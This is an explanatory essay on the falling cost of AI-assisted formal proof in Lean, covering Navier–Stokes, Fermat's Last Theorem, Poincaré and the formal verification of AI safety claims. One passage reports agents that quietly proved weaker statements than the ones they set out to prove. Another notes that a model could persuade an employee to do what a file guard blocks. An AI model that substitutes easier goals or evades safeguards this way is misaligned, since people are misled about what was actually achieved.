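On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The system proved that the equations allow a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force to reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and a model called GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

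OpenAI has not published what the formalization cost. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), its executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", but that is a separate and probably much larger expense.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* uses the 17 hours to estimate how far the cost of formalization has fallen. It starts from the old rule of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper would need 132,800 hours of human work. Comparing this with 17 hours, the post concludes that the cost has dropped by four orders of magnitude. But that sets hours of labour against elapsed time, during which any number of agents may have been running, and the factor of 20 is a guess. The calculation gives a rough idea of how much faster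 formalization has become, but it doesn't measure the change in price.

### What more money can buy

Paying for more agents makes the work faster when a proof divides into many statements that they can work on at the same time. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without a break would need almost two years to produce the six billion tokens of the Fermat run. The run used dozens of agents and took 11 days.

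Adding agents helps less when one result has to wait for another. The two deepest parts of the Fermat proof stayed unfinished until the final minute, when one last statement completed both. Lu and colleagues also had to wait for people to decide whether the paper or the formal version was wrong, and more agents would have brought them more such questions. The combinatorics project had 5,000 times as many agents as *Bandit Algorithms* and took about half as long, but the projects differ enough that this is weak evidence.

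In all of these projects, the agents also had a proof to follow. The Fermat agents worked from a textbook account, and Lu and colleagues' agents worked from a published paper. GPT-6 Astra formalized an argument that a stronger model had just found, and finding it took about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the whole Fermat formalization used. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis likewise needed new mathematics as well as Lean code. Most claims that people would like to prove about AI systems don't have even an informal proof. Some of those claims may be false, in which case they can't be proved with any amount of computing.

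Published projects are also mostly the ones that worked. In their survey of the field, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Jiang, Liang and colleagues caution that their cases give no estimate of how often such research succeeds, and they ask teams to disclose the resources they used and each human intervention. At present, teams mainly disclose failures when they report successes. Anthropic mentioned its failed attempts at Fermat after a later one had worked. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted that week. More than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the announcement reports a solution to only one of those. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, working on related equations, released three results with Lean proofs that same day but held back a fourth because its formal check was unfinished, according to Computational Complexity's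 *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

Benchmarks are more informative here because they fix the list of tasks in advance and count a model's failures. Autoform-Hard, from the evaluation company Vals AI, has 56 research-level formalization tasks. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports that the best model solved 49 of them in November 2026 and the next two solved 48 each. A success rate of seven in eight is very high for research mathematics, but it is not enough for a developer who needs one particular guarantee if the model fails to prove it.

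## Missing libraries and how much of the cost they cause

Anyone writing a formal proof has to formalize every result it uses that isn't already in a library, including published theorems that a proof on paper could just cite. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could use all of Mathlib, and still wrote more than five times as much code as Mathlib contains. Mathlib has much less of what a proof about an AI system would use, so any estimate of the work such a proof takes has to include formalizing the missing theory.

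### How a footnote became 650,000 lines

The Poincaré conjecture says that a finite three-dimensional space with no edge can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003 using Ricci flow, an equation that gradually evens out a space's curvature. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to turn the proof into about 2.8 million lines of Lean, following a 2007 book by John Morgan and Gang Tian.

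Ricci flow relies on calculus, so it applies only to smooth spaces, whereas the Poincaré conjecture also covers spaces that are only continuous. Morgan and Tian address this in an opening footnote by citing the classical result that every three-dimensional space of this kind has a smooth structure. In Lean, that result and its supporting theory take up about 650,000 lines, more than the whole of Flyspeck.

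The work can start to grow with the statement, since someone has to write the cited result in Lean and define anything Mathlib lacks. Mathlib already defines continuous and smooth spaces, so that step was easy here. The proof is harder because it cites other results. The agents have to formalize any of these that Mathlib lacks, then any missing results that their proofs cite, and so on until every chain of citations ends in Mathlib.

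A definition is also not much use without basic theorems about it. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, describe a project that needed sheaf cohomology, a standard tool of modern geometry. Mathlib had the definition but no collection of theorems for working with it, so the agents kept arguing directly from the definition, and many files filled up with small, one-off proofs about cohomology.

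Formalizers also write code to connect sources that define the same thing differently. The two books on the odd order theorem give different definitions of a "type I" subgroup. A reader can treat the definitions as the same, but Nie and colleagues had to prove formally that they are equivalent, and that proof depends on another theorem of group theory.

It is hard to know in advance how much earlier mathematics a formalization will need. Nie and colleagues' project, FormaTheoria, aims at the classification of finite simple groups, the groups from which all finite groups are built. People gave the agents three books. By following citations, the agents found twelve more books and papers, which supplied 680 of the 1,037 pages they consulted. The deepest theorem in the finished code is at the end of a chain of 458 results and definitions, each using the one before it. Half of the results and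 definitions behind that theorem have chains of at most two, so a developer who sampled a few typical steps to estimate the work would probably have missed the long chain.

The same project's deepest theorem depends on about 75,000 theorems and definitions. About 60 per cent of them were already in Mathlib, which gives an idea of how much work an existing library saves.

### Background theory as a share of the code

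Zhang and colleagues report that about 48 per cent of the Poincaré code is background theory and shared infrastructure. They got this figure by asking an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, to separate the code for Perelman's proof from the theory supporting it. Their examples of background include the theorem that Ricci flow can always run for at least a short time. Ricci flow is the proof's main tool, so someone else could reasonably count that theorem as part of the proof and get a lower share for background.

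The smooth-structure result alone is between a fifth and a quarter of the project's code, and over 40 per cent of the background if all of it counts as background. One missing theorem can therefore have a large effect on the total, so the number of missing theorems would be a poor measure of the work involved.

For the odd order theorem, the background share was roughly 73 per cent, or about 110,000 of 150,000 lines. The difference between the two figures doesn't show that missing libraries had become a smaller problem by 2026. The odd order count includes general algebra that Gonthier's team had to build, much of which is now available to Lean projects in Mathlib. The team also wrote concise proofs by hand, while AI agents tend to write long ones, which adds lines to both the background and the main proof.

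### Why a finished proof does not fill the gap

The 13 million lines of the Fermat proof still leave many gaps in formalized number theory, because the agents proved the deep theorems along the way only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Anthropic says the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". Zhang and colleagues add that its repository is an unmaintained research artefact that takes no contributions, so anyone who wants to build on it has to extract and reorganize the useful parts.

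Ilin and Nugent's project shows in more detail what is wrong with such code. They gave agents the statement of a theorem about sheaf cohomology and a textbook proof, and within nine working days had a complete formal proof of about 5,000 lines. One of the two researchers, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing it as a possible addition to a library. In several places the agents set out to prove x = y, noticed that the rest of the proof needed only "if x = 0 then y = 0", and proved that instead. This was a sensible shortcut for the task, but the weaker result is useless to anyone who needs the equation.

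The agents had also written 62 definitions, and the reviewer considered only one of them well made. Another just renamed the statement that a number is less than the dimension of a space. Lean's automatic tactics work from the form of an expression, so they can fail on the new name even when they would have worked on the original. Other definitions were too narrow, which is worse, because a later user has to build the general version and then transfer every theorem to it. Ilin and Nugent write that this can be harder than starting over.

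The agents spent about two weeks responding to the review. They made every specific change the reviewer asked for, even when it meant rewriting a lot of code. But they could not find similar problems by themselves, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. Claude's share of the whole project would have cost about $13,000 at standard prices, although the team paid for a $200 subscription. Since then, AI models have become much better at writing proofs. Nobody has repeated the review with a newer model, so it is unclear whether they have also become better at choosing definitions.

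The clean-up may be easier in some subjects. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes an AI-written version of a standard textbook as "correct but rough", with unnecessarily weak definitions and long-winded proofs. It estimates that an expert could turn it into something much closer to a reusable library in days rather than weeks. Nobody had yet done that work, and the estimate concerns a textbook whose definitions mathematicians settled long ago.

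Kevin Buzzard takes a more favourable view of the Fermat code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* quotes him as saying the project shows that AI-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon", because the proof has many layers. The agents built thousands of results on their own definitions, and a badly wrong definition would probably have caused trouble somewhere. But those definitions only had to suit one proof. Buzzard still plans to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, as he promised when he applied for funding.

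Separate projects also tend to produce separate libraries. Another team formalized the Poincaré conjecture in Lean at about the same time as Zhang and colleagues, and the two teams describe Ricci flow differently. Someone who wants to use a theorem from each project has to connect the two descriptions first. The problem is greater between proof assistants. Nie and colleagues had to formalize the odd order theorem again in Lean, even though Rocq already had libraries for it.

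### Libraries meant for reuse

Mathlib's reviewers try to prevent these problems by asking for each result in a general form. One example is the strong law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent measurements approaches the expected value. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) points out that textbooks usually assume all the measurements are mutually independent, while Mathlib's version only requires each pair to be independent. The textbook version follows from Mathlib's in a few steps, as do other versions that a textbook author might not have thought of. Reviewing code to this standard takes time, and Mathlib has taken about nine years to reach 2.5 million lines.

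FormaTheoria combines speed with some of this discipline. Its agents produced more than 994,000 lines in about seven months, and AI reviewers checked each definition against its source before anyone could rely on it. An approved definition could change only if it conflicted with another. The most heavily used definition supports 6,016 others. Conflicts led to changes in 284 definitions and theorems, about two thirds of them in two sections of one book, both of which draw heavily on the other sections. This suggests that people could prevent many later repairs by carefully examining a few central definitions. Nie and colleagues nevertheless say that building quickly did not by itself give them a concise and reusable library.

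The company Axiom has since overtaken them. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October Axiom completed the whole classification in Lean, in 24 days and about 43.1 million lines, building on existing formalizations. That is about 17 times the size of Mathlib. No group of volunteers could review that much code line by line at Mathlib's usual pace.

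Tau Ceti is an attempt to build a reusable library without that review. It started in July 2026, and one of the organizations behind it is Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. People write and review "roadmaps" that set out which mathematics to formalize and how. AI agents write all the code, and other agents review it using instructions written by people. The reviewing agents have to look for definitions that don't match the intended mathematics, statements that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions, and proofs that move the difficulty elsewhere without resolving it. They also judge whether each result is general enough and easy to find.

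Tau Ceti's maintainers say that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, and expect trust to grow as people and agents prove more theorems with them. The maintainers follow Mathlib's design decisions and keep up with its changes through automatic updates. They do not submit code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors may adapt whatever they find useful. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, lists several projects that have already started to build on Tau Ceti, including Hex, a computer algebra library.

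Tau Ceti limits each contribution to 3,000 added lines, so moving all of the Poincaré code there would take more than 900 contributions, each with its own review. Zhang and colleagues instead plan to remove duplication, generalize their definitions, and possibly contribute selected parts. Contributors to Tau Ceti also have to pay for their own agents, and its maintainers say they barely have a budget for reviews.

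A smaller example is *CausalSmith* (2026), an AI system for research on causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. When a proof needs a missing lemma, the system can write it in a general form and add it to a shared library. A check ensures that the new lemma doesn't depend on files from the paper that prompted it, because otherwise anyone using the lemma would also have to import that paper's code.

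### What exists for proofs about AI

Neural networks calculate with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A proof about a network as it actually runs therefore needs a formal account of rounding. It also needs numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies how such errors build up over a long calculation. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched the main formal libraries for results on numerical methods in late 2026:

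| Collection | Items | About numerical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (theorems and lemmas) | about 182,000 | 13 |
| Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs (entries) | 1,040 | 12 |
| Released Rocq packages | 593 | 19 |
| Four Lean benchmarks (problems) | 7,091 | 1 |

The rows use different units, and one entry or package can contain hundreds of theorems, so the counts do not show that Rocq has more on the subject than Isabelle. Newer libraries outside these collections have begun to fill the gap. Fountoulakis and colleagues' own library, VSCL, includes selected material from all 28 chapters of a standard reference on numerical accuracy, along with material on probability and optimization.

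Rocq has long had a mature library for floating-point arithmetic, called Flocq. Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are fast but of little use in proofs, because outside code does the calculation and the kernel has no definition of it to use in proofs. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) defines the arithmetic in Lean and proves that several fast programs carry it out exactly. It covers standard formats, small formats that save memory in machine learning, and user-defined formats. *FLoPS* (2026) formalizes P3109, a family of small formats.

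An example from George and colleagues shows why these details matter. Suppose a computer keeps 16 significant binary digits and calculates ax + b, where a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1. The exact answer is −2⁻¹⁸. Some processors can multiply and add in one operation, rounding only at the end, and get the exact answer here. Others round after the multiplication. The product is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸, but the closest available number is 1, so adding −1 gives 0. A proof about ax + b in exact arithmetic would not reveal this difference. FloatLib includes a proof that each rounding in this format changes a number by at most one part in 2¹⁶, provided the number is not extremely small. One can use such bounds to prove a limit on the total error.

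Machine-learning code also needs a *semantics*, a formal definition of what each instruction does. *TorchLean* (2026) provides one for neural networks in Lean, including 32-bit arithmetic defined bit by bit. Most large networks run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once, which need formal definitions too. *A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (2019), by NVIDIA engineers, gives a formal model of how parallel tasks on the company's GPUs share memory, with some of the proofs in Rocq. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library for more general theory about programs, which its developers hope will do for computer science what Mathlib has done for mathematics.

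Tests on GPU programs suggest that this work has practical value. Fountoulakis and colleagues examined the five best entries in a 2026 competition to write fast programs for a standard matrix calculation, some written with AI agents. All five had passed the competition's tests, and the winner was 107 times faster than the baseline. When they generated 1,050 test cases with the competition's own software, the winner failed 155, each of the other four failed at least three, and the baseline passed them all. A proved error bound would cover every input that meets its assumptions. But a bound for the textbook method applies to a GPU program only if someone also proves that the program carries out that method, so both the semantics and the numerical analysis are necessary.

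Existing libraries cover probability better. Shum is formalizing an undergraduate textbook with 81 definitions and 127 theorems, and can take many of the main results from Mathlib. Shum also cites separate formalizations of Brownian motion, a basic model of random movement, and of statistical learning theory, which studies when a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data.

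Even a good library can mislead people who write specifications. Functions in Lean, as in Rocq, have to return a value for every input, so Mathlib gives an expected value of 0 to any quantity that doesn't have a finite one. If the expected damage from an AI system is infinite, the formal statement that it is at most 1 still holds, because Mathlib sets the expected value to 0. Shum ran into a similar problem with the variance of a random quantity. The first version compiled but lacked the condition that the relevant average exists, which Shum had to add.

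Proving claims about physical systems requires differential equations and control theory. Isabelle's archive has had a library on ordinary differential equations since 2012. Specialized tools also exist, such as KeYmaera, a prover for systems in which software makes decisions while objects move continuously. Jeannin and colleagues used it in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) to prove when certain instructions to pilots are safe. A developer working in Lean cannot simply import these results, just as Nie and colleagues could not import the odd order theorem.

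### Do library gaps account for most of the cost?

When people wrote the proofs, filling library gaps sometimes took the most work. Gonthier's team, for example, spent more time on its libraries than on anything else. Flyspeck is a weaker example, because Hales put so much work into revising the mathematics and making the calculations feasible.

The best available measurement for proofs written by AI is the Poincaré project's 48 per cent, which is a share of the code, not of the cost. The whole project spent about $25,000 on subscriptions and servers. If the cost was proportional to the number of lines, the 650,000 lines behind the footnote cost between $5,000 and $6,000. That excludes the mathematicians' time, but it is still a small sum for a theory of that size.

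The same project suggests that building the library first can be inefficient. Starting in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to formalize large parts of the background from textbooks before working on the conjecture. They produced about 500,000 lines, but progress was slow and the code disappointed them. In September they started again, and the agents completed the main proof and the background it needed in just over two weeks. The team had learned a lot by then and organized the work differently, so the order was probably only one reason for the improvement.

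A library gap is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it used to be for someone who needs a single theorem proved in well-understood mathematics. Agents can write the special cases that the proof requires, and it doesn't matter much if nobody else can use them. AI developers, however, keep changing their systems and would want new proofs each time. A general theory of rounding errors would help with every new model, while one written around the details of a single network might have to be replaced along with it. Developers therefore have more reason than the Fermat team to pay for good definitions and expert review, whose costs AI has reduced less than those of other parts of the work.

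Researchers are only beginning to develop useful ways to measure reuse. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) tests whether a single theorem from Mathlib already proves each supposedly new result. It also checks whether the formal proofs use earlier results where the textbook does, instead of deriving them again. Such tests can detect duplication, but they can't determine whether a definition will suit future projects.

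### Gaps that more labour does not fill

With enough work, people and agents can formalize floating-point arithmetic from published standards and numerical analysis from textbooks, and a reviewer can compare the result with the source. Parts of a GPU's behaviour may be harder to formalize because the manufacturer has not published them. Someone at the company may know exactly how the chip adds a long list of numbers, but outsiders need access to that information.

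Statistical learning theory is also limited because its standard results assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Agents can formalize every theorem in the field, but it takes empirical evidence to tell whether that assumption holds for a chatbot that people start using in unexpected ways.

Some terms in a safety specification, such as harm and manipulation, have no accepted mathematical definition in any book. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers, by contrast, could compare the formal definition of Ricci flow with Morgan and Tian's book. An agent could write a hundred definitions of manipulation in an afternoon. Lean would accept any that were well-formed, and the agent could then prove theorems about each of them. People would still have to decide which definition, if any, describes what they want to prevent.

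## How the proof route and the division of work change the cost

Different proofs of a theorem rely on different earlier results, so the choice of proof determines which library gaps someone has to fill. How a team divides the work also affects the cost, because people and agents can spend months on results that nobody uses. Nobody has formalized a major theorem by two different routes and published both costs, so the evidence comes mainly from choices that teams made during their projects.

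### The route to Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's agents followed the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the 1990s, while Kevin Buzzard's project follows a modern one. Both proofs begin by supposing the theorem is false. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, the solution defines the *Frey curve*, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). The rest of each proof shows that no such curve can exist.

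In the original proof, Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor show that the Frey curve is *modular*, meaning it corresponds to a modular form, a function with many symmetries. Every modular form has a whole number called its level. Kenneth Ribet's theorem implies that the Frey curve must then also be linked to a form of level 2, but no form of the right kind has that level. The argument needs two other deep theorems. Barry Mazur's theorem rules out a case that Ribet's does not cover, and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem supplies the first link between the curve and a modular form, which is the starting point for Wiles's argument.

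The modern route avoids both Ribet's theorem and Langlands–Tunnell, but it depends on other substantial results. In the Lean community's chat archive (2025), Buzzard lists the results from the 1980s that his project will assume. They include Mazur's theorem and a result about Hilbert modular forms, which generalize modular forms. The second result in turn needs a theory of certain surfaces. Buzzard can assume these results because his project is only a reduction to them, whereas the agents had to prove everything they used. Which route takes less work therefore depends on what one may assume, and nobody knows how much work the older route saved, because nobody has formalized the modern proof in full.

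The agents clearly saved work by proving the deep theorems only in the cases they needed. One lemma, which they first expected to take days and later months, shows how large the saving can be. It guarantees that a curve's discriminant, a number calculated from the curve's equation, contains a prime whose exponent is not a multiple of p. The proof for curves in general needs Ribet's theorem, but the proof for the Frey curve needs only arithmetic. In excerpts that Anthropic published, an agent noticed that this curve's discriminant is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so the exponent of 2 is 8 less than a multiple of p. Since p is a prime and at least 5, it doesn't divide 8, and the exponent of 2 is therefore not a multiple of p.

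The project's documentation therefore warns that none of the restricted theorems "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used one AI agent to compare selected results with the original papers and a second to check the comparison. Some results covered only Frey curves, and others used different definitions from the papers, but none of these differences revealed a mathematical error.

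The agents also reused an existing proof for small primes. Buzzard explains on Xena that they formalized enough of Mazur's work to handle primes from 17 upwards. In the 19th century, Ernst Kummer had proved Fermat's Last Theorem for *regular* primes, for which a method based on factorizing aᵖ + bᵖ in a larger number system works. The smallest irregular prime is 37, so Kummer's result covers all the odd primes below 17.

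Best, Birkbeck and colleagues had already formalized Kummer's result in Lean, and they too chose a convenient route. They derived the hardest step from a theorem of David Hilbert's that was a forerunner of class field theory, so they did not have to formalize that much larger theory.

Agents sometimes changed their proof route during the run. On the fifth day, one agent argued that an operator was compact, a strong property, before finding that the result it was working on didn't need compactness. On the tenth, an agent replaced a statement that required difficult analysis of modular forms with an algebraic version for which the project already had most of the tools.

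### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, formalizing a proof led to a simpler one. The mathematician Peter Scholze proposed the project in December 2020. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about liquid vector spaces, part of a new foundation for analysis, and he wanted a computer to check the proof because it was so intricate that some doubt remained. Johan Commelin led a team that formalized the central technical step by the end of May 2021 and, with Adam Topaz, the full theorem by July 2022. Chen and colleagues estimate that the project took roughly eighteen months of sustained effort.

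The original proof used a Breen–Deligne resolution, a sequence of groups and maps whose existence depends on stable homotopy theory. Lean had no library for that branch of topology, so the team wrote down the few properties of the resolution that the proof used and continued from there. Commelin then realized that a much simpler, explicit sequence has the same properties, so no part of the proof needed stable homotopy theory anymore.

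The team had to list which properties of a standard tool the proof uses before continuing, while someone reading the proof on paper has little reason to ask. The high price of human labour probably also helped the team find a way to avoid building a library, which would have taken months. Agents that can write 650,000 lines of background theory for a few thousand dollars have less reason to look for a way to avoid it.

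### The Poincaré project starts again

Halfway through their work on the Poincaré conjecture, Zhang and colleagues changed how they divided it. The team had three AI engineers and a group of mathematicians. Their first attempt, the textbook-based work described above, had produced about 500,000 lines by the end of August 2026.

During that attempt, the engineers found it hard to tell how far they had got. A typical task was to formalize a chapter of a book or a section of the blueprint, which had no precise end point. When an agent got stuck, it was often unclear what was missing. The mathematicians reviewed the code only after the agents had written it, too late to influence what the agents worked on.

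One early success depended on a better proof route. An AI system tried and failed to formalize the Hopf–Rinow theorem, which concerns, among other things, when two points in a curved space have a shortest path between them. A mathematician then rearranged the proof into a clearer sequence of steps, and the system completed the formalization by late July.

In September, Zhang and colleagues started over with 90 milestones spread along the proof in Morgan and Tian's book. They spaced the milestones by the amount of Lean code they expected rather than by pages. For each milestone, they fixed a Lean statement and the definitions it needed. Agents then sketched each milestone's proof informally and listed the results it depended on. These lists showed which milestones different agents could work on at the same time and which ones needed the same background theory.

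Mathematicians reviewed the statements before or while the agents proved them. They first compared each statement with the book and with its later uses, then checked the full version that Lean produces, which shows hidden assumptions. Agents could report a problem with a milestone but could not change it. If a statement was wrong, the coordinator corrected it and reopened only the reviews that the correction affected. A program compiled and merged each finished piece, so the engineers could use one another's results without reading the proofs.

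Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Simons Foundation that in large Lean projects "the mathematician is a program manager" who designs the structure of the proof while others fill in the missing parts. He was talking about managing human volunteers, but the mathematicians on the Poincaré project had much the same job.

The main formalization took just over two weeks and produced 3.2 million lines, which the team later trimmed to 2.8 million. That is about 200,000 lines a day, compared with about 4,000 a day between May and August. Zhang and colleagues attribute this fiftyfold acceleration mainly to the milestones, but the four months they had spent learning the subject and writing a blueprint also contributed, as did the stronger models that AI companies released over the summer.

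Of the $25,000 the team spent on AI subscriptions and servers, about $20,000 went to subscriptions, equivalent to about 100 monthly plans at $200 each. Most of the rest paid for computers to compile Lean. The total excludes salaries. If the three engineers worked full time from May to mid-September, their time would have cost over $100,000 at the rate of $100,000 per work-year used above for Flyspeck. The mathematicians' time would add to that.

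### What the mathematicians contributed

The agents could not make progress on milestone 28 because its proof needed an argument they didn't have. The milestone was a bound on curvature, which the larger proof uses to study where Ricci flow breaks down. Mathematicians often prove such bounds by contradiction. They suppose the bound fails, which gives a sequence of examples that violate it more and more badly. They magnify each example until its curvature at a chosen point has a standard size, then use a *compactness theorem* to find a limit, a single space that the magnified examples approach. Finally, they show that no space could have the limit's properties.

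The agents had a compactness theorem, but it applied only to *complete* spaces, in which one can travel any distance in any direction without reaching an edge. Milestone 28 needed a limit of small pieces of space, which have edges. The mathematicians recognized that the proof needed a separate, local compactness argument, although the agents had seemed to be failing to apply a theorem they already had. The mathematicians worked out how to reach the contradiction from there and pointed to the relevant passages in the literature. The agents then had a list of specific results to prove.

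The mathematicians also intervened to decide how general some statements should be. At milestone 22, they restricted one estimate to three dimensions because the proof required no more. They kept a related result in every dimension because its proof works by induction, using the result in lower dimensions to prove it in higher ones. Restricting that result would have made it harder to prove, although a special case often takes less work, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

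Milestones 64 and 65 concern families of closed curves. The mathematicians noticed that one step needed a ring-shaped surface joining two loops, which the existing assumptions didn't guarantee. They also strengthened milestone 64 to require the approximating curves themselves, with bounds on their error, rather than only a proof that a good approximation exists. Milestone 65 could then use those curves directly.

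Formalizing whole books makes more sense when the books are the goal. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, used thousands of agents to turn 26 open-access textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Zhang and colleagues wrote about as much code before their restart, but for Rammal and colleagues every finished chapter was part of the intended result.

### How Prove2Me coordinates agents

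The early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem had also failed because the agents coordinated poorly. According to DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind Prove2Me, the proof was too large and interconnected for any one agent to manage, and the agents duplicated one another's work. Anthropic adds that the agents had trouble with their memory, and that a shared record of the proof helped.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why writing a proof outline with `sorry` in the gaps and having each agent fill some of them does not work well on a large scale. When an agent changes one file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Agents editing the same files also interfere with one another, so someone has to review and merge their changes, and in the largest projects everyone ends up waiting for the merges.

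Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proofs. Once an agent has posted a statement, nobody can edit it. Any agent can then submit a proof or disproof. A proof can rely on other statements on the platform, including ones nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a *proof-sketch*.

Their main example is a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019, which settled a problem known as the sensitivity conjecture. Take the corners of an n-dimensional cube and choose more than half of them. Then at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. The proof uses the eigenvalues of a matrix, numbers that describe how much it stretches space in certain directions, and combines three facts:

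1. There is a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for each corner of the cube, in which the entry for two neighbouring corners is 1 or −1 and every other entry is 0. Half of its 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
2. If one deletes the rows and columns of the corners that were not chosen, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is still at least √n. This follows from a general result, Cauchy's interlace theorem.
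3. The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at most the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

The proof-sketch assumes these facts and a small supporting lemma, and derives the theorem from them. Each fact becomes a separate task, and an agent can prove it without downloading or compiling the main theorem. When every task has a proof, the platform automatically marks the theorem as proved. In practice, the tasks have their own proof-sketches, so the statements form a dependency graph, which the Fermat agents used to decide what to work on next.

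Agents must describe every statement in ordinary language, and others can search these descriptions before posting something new. Contributors earn credit when other proofs use their statements. Agents can also disprove statements, which was useful during the work on Huang's theorem. One agent built a proof-sketch on a statement that another agent disproved. The first agent then added a missing condition, and the corrected version completed that part of the proof.

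However, keeping the proofs separate contributed to the duplication in the Fermat code described above, which makes the code longer and harder to maintain.

The platform was one of several differences between the failed attempts and the successful one. Anthropic also used new software to run the team of agents, and the successful run could build on code from the earlier attempts. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes the platform as the only difference, but nobody has published a test that changes only the platform.

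Mathematicians checked the Poincaré milestones, while the Fermat agents wrote and reviewed almost all of their intermediate statements themselves. Either approach can produce a valid proof, because the kernel confirms that the final statement follows from the axioms. A bad intermediate statement wastes work but cannot make the final theorem false. Reviewing milestones can therefore save time and money, but someone must still review the final statement.

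### Designing AI systems for a cheap proof

AI developers can design a system so that its safety is easier to prove, whereas mathematicians can't change Fermat's Last Theorem and can only look for an easier proof. Hales's rule against verifying code that wasn't written to be verified applies to AI systems too. Planning for a proof from the start usually takes less work than looking for one afterwards.

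Suppose a company wants to guarantee that an AI agent never deletes customers' backups. It could try to prove something about the neural network's output for every input the network might receive. Or it could send all the agent's file operations through a small program that blocks the deletion of backups. It would then have to prove that this program works and that the agent has no other way to reach the files. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid when the company replaces the network, provided the new one has no additional access.

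Developers can also create convenient special cases, whereas the Fermat agents were lucky that the Frey curve's discriminant has such a simple form. For example, a developer can make a program reject inputs outside a certain range, so that a proof only has to cover the rest. Precise specifications for the connections between components would serve the same purpose as the Poincaré milestones, since different people could then prove things about each component separately.

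A shortcut in a mathematical proof doesn't weaken the theorem, however, while restricting an AI system to make a proof easier limits what the system can do for customers. Fermat's Last Theorem still holds for all exponents, even though the agents proved only a special case of Ribet's theorem. But an agent that can never delete a backup, for example, can't delete one when a customer asks it to, and the company that sells it may lose business to competitors whose systems are less restricted.

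Simple safeguards also work only against harms that a program can recognize. A program can easily detect an instruction to delete a file, but detecting a message that persuades an employee to delete it is much harder. To prevent that, a developer has to reason about the model's outputs and the people who read them. Developers also cannot reorganize a trained network the way a programmer reorganizes code. They choose its overall design and its training data, but the training process sets the numbers that determine its behaviour.

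Finally, Zhang and colleagues could lay out 90 milestones because Morgan and Tian's book already contained the proof. When the agents got stuck at milestone 28, the mathematicians knew that the result was true and where to look for the missing argument. If agents got stuck on a safety claim about a new AI system, their supervisors would usually have no such book and might not be able to tell whether an argument was missing or the system was unsafe.

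## Stating the right claim

A proof takes less work with a good plan, but it is worthless if its formal statement doesn't mean what people wanted to prove. Lean cannot detect this, just as it could not detect the wrong age for Alice. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before trusting a Lean proof. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and someone has to read the Lean statement to answer it. The other three are about checking the proof.

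### False statements and empty ones

Buzzard's example is a failed attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. Slightly rearranged, it is:

```
∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

`ℕ` is another way to write `Nat`, the type of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The line means that for any such n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But a, b and c can all be 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Fermat's theorem covers only positive numbers. A team that made this mistake might waste a lot of money looking for a proof, but it would not get a false guarantee, because no proof exists.

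A mistake in a safety specification can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company wants its AI agent to ask for approval before any action with more than a 1 per cent risk of losing data. An engineer writes:

```
theorem asks_first (a : Action) (h : risk a > 1) : asksApproval a
```

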